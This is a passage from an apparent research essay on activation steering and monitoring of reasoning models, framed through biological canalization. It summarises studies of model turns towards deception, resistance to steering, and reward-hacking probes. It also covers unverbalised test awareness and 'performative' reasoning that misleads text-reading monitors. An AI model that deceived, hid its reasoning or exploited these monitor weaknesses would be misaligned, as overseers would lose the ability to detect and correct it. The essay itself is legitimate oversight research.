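Gröger and colleagues also measured how far a vector could change before its effect disappeared. At least half the effect typically remained after a rotation of up to 50 degrees, but only up to 26 degrees if the rotation was towards the vector for another trait. Behaviours that tolerated larger changes were easier to find by chance. Adding random noise to the weights produced no improved copies for the least tolerant quarter of behaviours, but produced some in 17 percent of cases for the most tolerant quarter. Common RNA structures are likewise robust and easy to reach, because many sequences produce them.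 But this shows only that robustness makes a behaviour easier to find. Wagner also argues that a robust form gives access to more new forms, which Gröger and colleagues didn't test.

None of these weight-noise studies compared how several models that behave alike in ordinary use respond to the same disturbance. The noisy copies that Gan and Isola produced would suit such an experiment. One could choose copies that score the same as the original on a broad range of tasks, give them all the same further training, and measure whether they diverge from one another more than repeated training runs of the original do.

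### Does more reliable reasoning leave less room for later training?

Training that makes reasoning more reliable could reduce what a model can learn later, but the evidence here is indirect. Gröger and colleagues trained their vectors on 15 versions of OLMo-2-7B, from early in its training to the finished assistant. Once a task became learnable this way, it remained learnable in every later version, including those trained to follow instructions and match people's preferences. This is evidence against a severe loss of the ability to learn. But the 17 tasks are standard benchmarks, and a loss might appear first in unusual tasks. The later training also had many aims besides reliable reasoning.

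A small experiment by Gan and Isola shows how variety could be lost. They trained a simple network to predict how curves continue. When they trained it on several types of curve, noisy copies of the network produced many different continuations. When they trained it only on straight lines, it predicted them almost perfectly and its noisy copies differed very little. The narrow range of examples seems to have reduced the variety, so training for accuracy on a broad range of problems might not have the same effect.

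The biological work suggests that whether robustness helps or hinders change depends on how a model becomes reliable. A model might learn several partly different methods for each problem, so that one can take over when another fails. In Whitacre's simulations, this kind of overlap kept systems evolvable. Or a model might always use one method and, when disturbed, fall back on the same few wrong answers. It would then resemble the version of the three-gene example in which drifting leads only to form B.

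The argument that robustness helps may not apply to language models, because developers usually continue training from one set of weights, not from a drifting population. The argument that it hinders may not apply either, because training isn't a blind search. For the three behaviours with the least tolerance, Gröger and colleagues found no successful noisy copies in any model, yet they had trained vectors for all three.

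A direct test would compare a model before training for reliability, the same model after it, and a third version given the same amount of other training, to separate the effect of reliability from that of training in general. Researchers would teach all three the same unfamiliar tasks with the same number of examples. If the more reliable version learned fewer of them than the third version did, reliability would have reduced the model's ability to learn new tasks. Comparing how many different methods each version uses before learning the tasks would show whether variety protects against that loss.

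## What does this imply for steering?

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it generates, usually by adding a vector to its activations. If deciding steps lead into attractors, steering the financial advisor to recommend the bond should be easy around the deciding sentence and hard a few sentences later. If the steering is too weak, its effect should wear off, and the trace should again move towards recommending the structured note.

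### How a valley responds to a steady push

The disturbances in the two-valley system so far were single displacements. Steering often stays on, because the program adds the same vector at every token. The closest equivalent is a constant force F:

dx/dt = x − x³ + F.

Suppose x has settled at +1. With F = −0.2, it moves to 0.88, and when the force ends it returns to +1. Once the force is stronger than 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the valley on that side disappears. So with F = −0.4, x crosses over and settles near −1.16, and when the force ends it moves to −1 and stays there. But if x is still at 0.05, right beside the ridge, a force slightly stronger than −0.05 sends it the other way, so diverting x after it has settled takes nearly eight times as much force.

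The attractor view therefore predicts that steering a settled trace should have little lasting effect until the steering reaches some threshold strength. This threshold should be much lower near the decision. If steering moves a trace without carrying it over the ridge, the trace should return once the steering stops.

### Is early steering more effective?

The best evidence on timing comes from *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of what makes a model start reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues told six models to answer directly, without explanation, then raised the activity of one to ten features, found with sparse autoencoders, at the first generated token only. On school mathematics problems, this increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, close to the 79.3 percent it reached when asked to reason step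 by step. In one example, the most likely first token changed from the start of an answer, such as a dollar sign, to "Let".

The same intervention worked less well at later tokens. With a single feature, the effect dropped sharply after the first token and soon almost vanished, while with ten features it faded gradually. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, steering raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by less than half a point in the 70-billion-parameter model.

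There may be simpler reasons than an attractor for steering to work early and fail late, though the pattern resembles what an attractor would produce. Llama-3.1-8B's direct answers averaged 17 tokens, and some end after about three, so late steering may begin when there is almost nothing left to change. He and colleagues also chose the features by their activity at the first token, which favours steering there. Once the model has written "Let", that word stays in the text and makes an explanation the natural continuation, even without an attractor.

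A fairer test of timing would compute a new vector for each position and have the model write the same amount of text after each intervention. It would also have to steer a choice like the advisor's, since these features affect whether a model reasons, not what it concludes.

### Steering a decision that shows before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer a choice, namely whether to call a tool. Their vector was the average activation before tool calls minus the average before other responses, read just before the first reasoning token. Adding it should encourage tool calls, and subtracting it should prevent them. They tried each on 100 cases where the model normally did the opposite. At the greatest strength they used, the decision changed this often:

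| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a control vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect depends on the direction of the steering vector.

The vector comes from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so it could have changed the decision at any sentence. The results therefore don't show whether the early activations settle the decision. To test that, the researchers would have to add the vector only before the first reasoning token.

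The results don't show a threshold either. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the share of induced tool calls rose from 16 to 38 to 62 percent as the researchers doubled and then tripled the steering strength. A smooth rise like this could still come from a sharp threshold in each case, if the thresholds differ between cases. Testing this would require running the same prompt many times at each strength.

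Steering induced Qwen3-4B to make a tool call in 29 percent of When2Call cases with reasoning switched off, and in 62 percent with it on. If reasoning brought the model back to its original decision, it should have made the model harder to steer. The comparison isn't clean, because a longer response also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

When steering succeeded, the model tended to justify the new decision in its reasoning. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged Qwen3-4B's induced tool calls on When2Call and agreed on how to classify 58 of them. In 53 of those 58, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, values or intentions to support the call. If the steering had stopped at that point,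 these invented reasons would have remained in the text and favoured the new decision.

### Do failed pushes look like returns?

The same judges also compared normal and steered responses in cases where steering did not change the decision. Across both models and both benchmarks, they agreed on the classification of 353 such cases at the greatest steering strength. They saw no meaningful difference in 239. In 104, the steered response hedged or re-evaluated more, and they classed only 2 as mainly wavering between actions. Each judge had to pick a single category, so some of the 104 may have wavered too. But in about two thirds of the cases, the reasoning never visibly left its course and so did not have to return to it, which is the kind of robustness seen in the mouse's face.

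Some cases do look like an effortful recovery from steering. Asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a steered model reasoned at length about whether that was a city or a state, then made the same tool call as before. When steering failed to prevent Qwen3-4B from calling a tool on When2Call, the model's reasoning was on average 2.3 times as long as normal, but when steering failed to induce a call, the length hardly changed. Extra length is therefore an unreliable sign of recovery, as it was for edits to the text.

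Steering can also change how a model reasons without changing its answer. In an example from *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), a model normally solves a problem in 17 steps. It took 12 steps when the researchers suppressed its tendency to try alternative approaches partway through, and 45 when they strengthened that tendency. It reached the correct answer all three times. As with edits to the text, the model's tendency to reach the single correct answer is enough to explain this.

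### A model that restarts while steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for responses that go off topic and then return to it. They gave five models 38 requests to explain how to do something, and added a vector for an unrelated concept at every token. They adjusted the vector's strength for each concept so that a language-model judge would score first attempts at about 30 out of 100.

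In one response, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. This partial recovery resembles that of x under a constant force, which can get back to 0.88 but not to 1.

The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer by restarting in 3.8 percent. The four smaller Llama and Gemma models each improved their answers this way in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

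If a general force restored the topic, more than 3.8 percent of responses should have recovered. That figure somewhat understates the recovery rate, because some responses never left their topic. As a rough correction, suppose first attempts scored 90 if they stayed on topic and 0 if they didn't. The actual average of 26.3 would then mean that about 71 percent went off topic, and about 5 percent of those recovered.

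But the judge counted only restarts that the model announced, and nobody knows how often a response drifted back without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for unannounced recovery, but it was unreliable. A person gave an average of 3.3 to responses that it rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. The steering also never stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how many responses would have recovered from temporary steering.

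To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses and had the model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison with steering left on, it restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the disturbance in its activations. Even without steering, at least 86 percent of the off-topic beginnings led to no announced restart.

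A second control concerns what happens after a restart, when the response often stays on topic although the steering continues. Perhaps the model simply continues the on-topic text it has just written. The researchers tested this with 447 episodes of successful resistance and scored the relevance of three kinds of steered text:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written with no text before it | 8.7 |
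| Continued from on-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| Written by the model after its own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points, slightly less than half of the 45.8-point rise after a real restart. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the particular wording of the correction, an internal mechanism, or both. Selection could also explain part of the gap. They count a restart as resistance only if the later attempt scores higher than the first, so the score of 54.5 after real restarts leaves out restarts that didn't improve the score, while the 30.4 after on-topic text includes all attempts.

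The effect of steering strength is consistent with an attractor but can also be explained without one. When the researchers tested ten strengths, successful restarts peaked slightly below the calibrated strength, at a rate of 1.0 percent. This is lower than 3.8 percent because the test used the same strength for every concept. The attractor view predicts such a peak because weak steering shouldn't dislodge the response and very strong steering shouldn't let it return. But the peak would also appear without an attractor, since weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering makes the text degenerate into repetition.

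The researchers also tried to remove whatever does the restoring, as biologists did with *Krüppel* and *knirps*. They found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with a wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Removing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 percent, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features cut successful restarts by 30 to 45 percent. Losing both repressors eliminated the whole effect in the fly, but most of the restarts remained here, so the 26 features can be only part of the cause.

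None of this involves a decision made during the response. The prompt sets the topic, so a return to it is more like dx/dt = 1 − x, where x approaches 1 from every starting point. The low rate is good news for people who use steering to make models safer, because this kind of resistance would seldom undo their work. But it may be possible to raise the rate. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off topic increased successful restarts to 14.8 percent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could block both harmful and helpful steering.

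### Intervening at the deciding sentence

Merrill and Srivastava intervened at the points where they had found, by resampling, a sharp turn towards deception. At each point, they kept the earlier text fixed and compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model had also written from there. They recorded the activations of the attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, for both sentences. Then they patched the model, replacing some of the activations for the deceptive sentence with those for the honest one, and measured how probable the deceptive sentence still was.

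They chose the heads using only the card game, taking the smallest set that at least halved the average probability per token. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3 percent of the model's heads. In new card game examples, patching lowered the probability by 45.5 to 75.4 percent, depending on the model. In the other four settings, including the financial advisor, it lowered it by 30.7 to 77.3 percent. Patching the same number of random heads typically lowered it by less than 15 percent, though by about 27 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than those from honest ones.

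So turns towards deception in quite different settings seem to depend on some of the same heads. But the measurement covers only one exact sentence. If the advisor becomes less likely to write "I'll recommend the structured note", it might write "The note is the best choice" instead. The honest sentence also uses different words, which alone could make the original wording less probable. Patching in a differently worded deceptive sentence from the same place would show how much of the effect comes from wording.

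Merrill and Srivastava tested actual behaviour in one model, R1-Distill Qwen-7B. In each of the five settings, they took ten prefixes that stopped just before a deceptive turn and steered the next 50 tokens towards honesty. The share of deceptive endings fell from 63.0 to 51.9 percent on average, and fell in every setting. They regard this as a lower bound on what steering could achieve, because the model could turn to deception again after the steering stopped.

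On the attractor view, such a second turn would be a return. Since the experiment measured only endings, it can't distinguish traces that left their course and came back from traces that never left. It also didn't test the same steering earlier or later in the trace, so it doesn't show that the deciding sentence is an especially good place to intervene.

### When steering fails

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a much less successful attempt. gpt-oss-20b moves through a grid where it has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers changed activations at up to the last 12 reasoning tokens and then forced the model to choose a move. When they added a vector associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as when they added a random vector of the same length. Replacing all the activations at those tokens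 with activations from a trace that favored another move produced that move in 20.8 percent of cases.

Adding a sentence to the text saying that the model's second choice was correct worked far better. The forced answer always switched to the second choice when the probability of the move the model would eventually make was below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95.

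Greater resistance at higher confidence can come from simple arithmetic rather than from the model being deeper in a valley. Suppose a model chooses between two moves, and a sentence lowers the log odds of the preferred one by 2. A probability of 60 percent then falls to 17 percent, while a probability of 95 percent falls only to 72 percent. The sentence changes the model's choice only in the first case, even though nothing pulls either probability back toward its starting value.

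The researchers warn against concluding from the failed steering that the activations don't matter. They tested only certain layers, directions and combinations of directions. They also knew of no direction that reliably steers this model, so they couldn't check whether their method would have worked with a good one. Even without a basin, the steering could have failed for two reasons. First, they chose these tokens because a probe could read from them how decided the model was, not what it had decided. Second, the rest of the reasoning, often more than a thousand tokens, was unchanged, and the model could still attend to it.

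In another small test, Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to stabilise the behaviour of a model that answers questions by searching for documents. They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. They built a vector from the difference between questions with stable, accurate runs and questions with more variable ones, and added it at the fourth step. The variation fell clearly for two of five questions, from 0.31 to 0.18 and from 0.27 to 0.12. For the other three it stayed the same or rose slightly, and the steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning.

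Mehta and Datta suggest that they may have steered too late or that changing a single layer wasn't enough. The vector may also have represented something else. A direction they built in a similar way for another analysis matched the difference between easy and hard questions almost exactly. Steering along it might make the model represent a question as easy without making it commit to anything.

Steering in the wrong direction can make a shallow valley look deep. Suppose the two-valley system had a second variable, y, that didn't affect x. No push along y would move x across the ridge, so an experimenter who mistook y for the decision would conclude that the system was extremely stable. Steering at the wrong layer can have the same effect, for instance if the model has already used the relevant information. Even a push in the right direction can be too weak to leave an activation plateau,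 and a plateau needn't be an attractor.

Steering too strongly misleads in the opposite way. When Cox and colleagues steered yes-or-no answers, they also steered each response in a random direction at right angles to their vector. At high strengths, random steering often changed about half of the answers, as guessing would. Steering along their vector always changed more. In the one reasoning model they tried, neither method changed many answers, so it's unclear whether that model was resistant to steering or the vector was wrong for it.

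### Controls for the advisor

To separate these explanations, researchers could apply the same push towards the bond in two kinds of trace. In the first, the advisor is undecided and the note has a probability of 50 percent. In the second, it has already turned to the note, with a probability of 95 percent. The steering would last for a few tokens and then stop. If a working push lowers the log odds of the note by 2, the average probability that a forced answer names the note would be:

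| Explanation | Undecided, right after the push | Settled, right after the push | Settled, ten sentences later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction or layer | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Strong preference without a valley | 12% | 72% | 72% |
| Valley | 12% | 72% | 95% |

The undecided traces show whether the push can affect this choice. If it can't, its failure in settled traces is not evidence that settling made the choice harder to change. Researchers have to force the model to answer right after the push, because resampling the rest of the trace would already include any later return to the state before the push.

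Researchers would then raise the steering strength gradually, repeating the test at each strength with random vectors of the same length. If there is a valley, traces that have settled on the note should return to it up to some strength and switch to the bond beyond that, while the text stays coherent and the random vectors have little effect. As in the two-way test, researchers would also need to push traces that have settled on the bond towards the note, to rule out a pull from the prompt.

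The remedy for failed steering depends on why it failed. If the steering vector points in the wrong direction, a stronger push won't help, and the researchers need a better vector. If the model has a strong preference but there is no valley, several weak pushes spread over the trace should add up. If there is a valley, the trace would recover between weak pushes, so steering would require either a single push strong enough to cross the ridge or an earlier push.

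## What does this imply for monitoring?

A monitor is a person or program that checks what a model is doing while it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should detect, so that a safeguard or human reviewer can step in.

If deciding steps lead into attractors, a late alarm is much less useful than an early one. In the two-valley system, a push of slightly more than 0.05 is enough to redirect a state at 0.05. Without a push, the state climbs to 0.35 after two units of time, and redirecting it then takes a push about seven times as large. After three units it reaches 0.71, and the push has to be about fourteen times as large.

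### Is there a warning before a commitment?

No monitor can predict how a trace will end more accurately than the outcome probability allows. The model computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, and resampling holds both fixed, so the activations add no information about the ending beyond that probability. If the structured note has a 50 percent probability, a monitor that reads the activations perfectly will still predict the wrong ending half the time.

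A monitor might still detect that a decision is close. In the earlier example with three possible next sentences, the note was at 50 percent and about to move to 90, 40 or 15 percent, a typical change of 28 points. At another prefix, it might be at 50 percent and stay there after the next sentence. The expected change is zero in both cases, because outcome probability has no drift, but only the first trace is about to commit.

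The blood cells showed warning signs of this kind when they became less alike, their genes varied more closely together, and they recovered more slowly. Such signs appear only if the old state loses its stability gradually. If the advisor commits because a random draw produces the word "note", there may be no warning signs beforehand.

Two studies of language models examined related questions, but neither measured this directly. Mehta and Datta compared activations between runs of the same question, much as the blood-cell study compared cells. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. At the fourth search step, questions whose runs had more similar activations also had less variable run lengths (a correlation of −0.35). They found no such link at the first two steps. Using activations from three unfinished runs per question, they could predict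 which questions would have variable runs, with an average AUC of 0.81.

This detects runs only after they have settled, which is too late for a warning. Much of the signal also comes from the retrieved documents. The correlation almost disappeared once Mehta and Datta accounted for how similar the retrieved text was, so a monitor might do as well by comparing the documents themselves. Runs can also settle on a wrong answer. Activations were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right.

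In the other study, *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the model reasoned about whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probes' AUC was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 for a classifier given only the text of the conversation. The same method gave 0.997 for a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

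The AUC rose to 0.976 after the reasoning. But by then the model had written out its argument, and Mendi and Bent warn that the probe may only be recovering information already in the text. Such a probe adds little for a monitor that can read the trace.

One could look for the warning signal seen in blood cells by running the advisor many times on a balanced prompt. Just before a juncture, the activations should become less similar across traces, while their components become more correlated with each other. But activations also become less similar as the traces' texts diverge, so one would need the same measurements on a prompt that nearly always leads to one product, for comparison.

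### Catching a turn towards deception

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise the sentences at which the probability of a deceptive ending jumps. They trained each classifier on four of their five settings and tested it on the fifth, so it couldn't succeed by learning words that matter in only one setting, such as "commission". The table gives the AUC for several kinds of information:

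| Information used | gpt-oss-20b | R1-Distill Qwen-14B | R1-Distill Llama-8B | R1-Distill Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence | 0.482 | 0.542 | 0.491 | 0.544 |
| Activations | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| Attention | 0.673 | 0.707 | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

Word counts did little better than guessing. The most useful attention features measured how much the model attended to the current sentence rather than earlier text, and how sharply this changed from one sentence to the next. How narrowly the model focused its attention mattered less. Merrill and Srivastava conclude that turns towards deception have a common pattern inside the model but not in their wording.

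The result for wording is weaker than it looks, because counting words ignores most of their meaning. People who read these junctures in the earlier check usually recognised the deception. A language model reading the same text might do equally well, but the table doesn't include one.

The AUCs are also modest for practical use. Suppose the classifier's scores for junctures and for ordinary sentences form two bell curves of equal width. At the best AUC in the table, 0.755, a threshold that flags 5 percent of ordinary sentences would catch about 25 percent of junctures. In traces of 50 sentences with one juncture each, that means roughly ten false alarms for every correct flag.

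These classifiers take the juncture sentence itself as input, so they detect a commitment but don't predict it. Detection can be early enough, because a program can delete the sentence and have the model write another, a kind of local revision that Merrill and Srivastava propose. In the example with three possible next sentences, the one that dwells on the commission raises the chance of the note from 50 to 90 percent. A perfect detector that always deleted this sentence would lower the overall chance of the note from 50 to 33 percent. A detector that caught it a quarter of the time, with 5 percent false alarms, would lower the overall chance only to about 47 percent.

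### Detecting that an answer has settled

The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* is meant to detect a different event, the point after which the model already gives its final answer if forced to answer. After each sentence, the probe reads the activations of the most recent sentences and assigns one of three labels: no answer yet, a temporary answer, or the final answer. It was trained on one set of competition mathematics problems. Two "final answer" labels in a row count as an alarm.

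| Model | Problems | At or after boundary | Too early | Never | Median delay | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Same set | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Three other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| gemma-4-26B | Same set | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| gemma-4-26B | Three other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same set | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
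| Qwen3-14B | Three other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The probes transfer fairly well to the other sets, which contain harder mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Gemma's low detection rate on the original set is puzzling, since the paper's appendix lists 95 percent for the best probe on that set.

The high detection rates don't show that the alarms were prompt. The paper describes detection as an alarm at the boundary or shortly after it, but the detected, early and missed shares add up to roughly 100 percent, so detection seems to include every alarm after the boundary, however late. On the original problems, the alarm came exactly at the boundary in only 4 to 27 percent of traces.

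The paper describes the delay both as a share of the trace and as a number of sentences, but the percent signs suggest a share. On that reading, if Qwen3-14B crosses the boundary at sentence 20 of a 40-sentence trace, the alarm typically comes around sentence 28. This delay matters little for saving tokens, because the program can still skip about 12 of the 20 unnecessary sentences.

The same eight sentences can matter a great deal for intervention. If the advisor has settled on the note, it may have used them to write reasons for the note, and those reasons remain in the text and favour it. If there is a valley, the trace has also had time to move further from the ridge. A program could delete everything back to the boundary, but a late alarm doesn't show where the boundary is. If the model is an agent that has already sent an email or moved money, deleting text won't undo that.

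These probes also detect whether an answer is final, but not what it is. To catch a bad recommendation, a monitor would also need to force an answer. The researchers trained and tested the probes only on traces in which reasoning clearly helped, and didn't try them on agents or open choices like the advisor's.

### Deliberation that no longer changes the answer

Text after the boundary can mislead a monitor that only reads the trace. The advisor might settle on the note at sentence 12 and then write, "But wait, this client is cautious. Let me compare the products again." A reader would conclude that the choice was still open, even if every forced answer after sentence 12 would be the note.

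*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls such text epiphenomenal reasoning. Sentences opened with words like "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, roughly 12 percent of sentences began with "but" both before and after it. A monitor therefore can't use these words to tell whether the answer may still change.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied a related problem in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. At each point in a trace, they compared three ways of finding the final answer: probing the model's activations, forcing it to answer immediately, and having a second language model read the text so far. They told the second model to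 name an answer only if the text had indicated one.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the reader matched them only later. In one response to a history question, the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90 percent before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

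Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the trace. A score of 0 means both rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227 on the same benchmarks.

The instructions to the reader account for part of the gap on easy questions. A monitor allowed to answer the questions itself could have predicted many of the model's answers immediately. That wouldn't help with the advisor, because knowing which product is best for the client doesn't show which one the model will recommend.

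Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning mainly to easy tasks, whereas *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds that the model family matters more than difficulty. A difference in what they measured may explain much of this disagreement. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* excluded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which is where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. Excluding the easiest cases narrows the range of difficulty, which can reduce its measured effect. Boppana and colleagues' own results are also compatible with both factors mattering, because the two models they tested differ considerably on GPQA-Diamond.

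The studies' findings about signs of doubt also seem to conflict, though they may be compatible. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0 percent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues therefore regard such steps as signs of real uncertainty. But they compared different responses, whereas the counts of "wait" and "but" were for the two halves of the same traces. A hard question could produce more signs of doubt throughout a trace, with no drop once the answer has settled.

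Even the lower rate would be a problem for a monitor. If all the responses had the same number of steps, nearly a quarter of these turns would come from responses where the probe's confidence stayed steady throughout.

Reconsiderations in the text also did not reliably signal a change in the probe's answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's answer as in other stretches, so the text changed after the activations did. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended on the length of the window and on how large a shift had to be to count.

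The text after the boundary may still be useful, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* warns against dismissing it because the paper's test covers only the forced answer. Von Recum and colleagues credit expressions of doubt with much of the recovery from edits, so rechecking that changes nothing in an undisturbed trace may correct a disturbed one. If so, removing it would make the model less robust, with no visible effect in ordinary use.

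### What can stopping early gain?

When a monitor detects a settled answer, a program can end the reasoning and use that answer. Boppana and colleagues did this whenever the probe's confidence reached a threshold. On MMLU, a threshold of 95 percent cut DeepSeek-R1's token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent cut token use by half and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

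In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final answer" label saved 39 percent of tokens on the original mathematics problems and kept 89 percent of the model's accuracy. Waiting for five such labels in a row saved 26 percent of tokens and kept 98 percent of accuracy. The tradeoff was much worse on logic puzzles, where stopping early saved only 6 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 percent.

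Stopping a trace early could in principle also raise accuracy, by preventing the model from abandoning a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues measured the largest possible gain with an oracle, a hypothetical rule that uses the correct answers to stop each trace at its best checkpoint. The oracle added two correct answers for each model, raising accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 percent on 110 test traces for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 77.5 to 80.0 percent on 80 test traces for one with 7 billion.

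No real rule came close. Zhou and colleagues tested 44 versions on the smaller model and 21 on the larger one, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. In the smaller model, one rule based on agreement between answers used 42 percent fewer tokens, but accuracy fell to 65.5 percent, which suggests that an answer can look stable for a while and still be wrong.

Stopping early gains little on mathematics problems because these models seldom lose a correct answer. At 348 of the 379 points where the smaller model already had the correct answer, all four fresh continuations kept it. Continued reasoning on these problems tends to lead back to the right answer. The advisor's incentive might instead pull it away from an honest recommendation, in which case stopping early could help more.

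Forecasting how a model's reasoning will end doesn't show whether stopping it now would help. Suppose the model would give an honest recommendation 90 percent of the time if forced to answer now, but only 60 percent of the time if it kept reasoning. A perfect forecast would already be 60 percent, because it includes the harm that further reasoning will do. The forecast could stay there for many sentences while the forced answers got steadily worse, so a stable forecast isn't evidence that continuing is harmless. Detecting the 30-point loss requires comparing the forecast with how often the forced answers are honest.

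Relying on the forced answer alone can be just as bad. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a misleading hint, the forced answer changed to a wrong one, which further reasoning nearly always corrected. A rule that stopped the reasoning as soon as the forced answer changed would have kept the wrong answer.

### How far do developers trust activation monitors?

Developers have a growing reason to read activations, because models' written reasoning may be revealing less. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites a report from OpenAI that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Consistent with this, Boppana and colleagues found that a probe tended to recover the final answer earlier in the traces of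 larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family.

Activation monitors have had some success outside multiple-choice tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) as it happens.

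Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

A more reliable monitor wouldn't by itself show whether a commitment is canalized. It could establish with certainty that the advisor now favours the note without showing whether an objection would change the recommendation. To test that, the monitor could pause the original trace, add the objection to a copy and let the model continue from the copy. Each test uses extra tokens, so it would make most sense just before an irreversible action.

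## Where does the biological analogy fail?

To call a trace canalized, we have to say what in a language model corresponds to an embryo's genes, surroundings and development. In the most natural mapping, the weights are the genes, the prompt is the surroundings, writing the trace is development, and the recommendation is the adult form. The sampler's random choices correspond to chance events during development.

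Loosely mapping canalization onto neural networks has caused problems before. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a theory by Juliani, Safron and Kanai that uses canalization and ideas from neural networks to explain mental illness. The theory puts autism among the conditions with too little canalization during inference, when the network is running rather than learning. But it also equates overfitting with too much canalization during inference, and the blog points out that other researchers treat autism as the classic case of overfitting. The theory explains very little if it can place autism at both ends of its scale.

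### What plays the part of the genes?

The prompt could also be the genotype, since every trace starts from it. So could the prefix, since it differs between traces and an edit to it resembles a mutation. Each choice turns "the recommendation is canalized" into a different claim:

| Genotype | What the claim means | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The recommendation survives small changes to the model | Add noise to the weights and run the same prompt |
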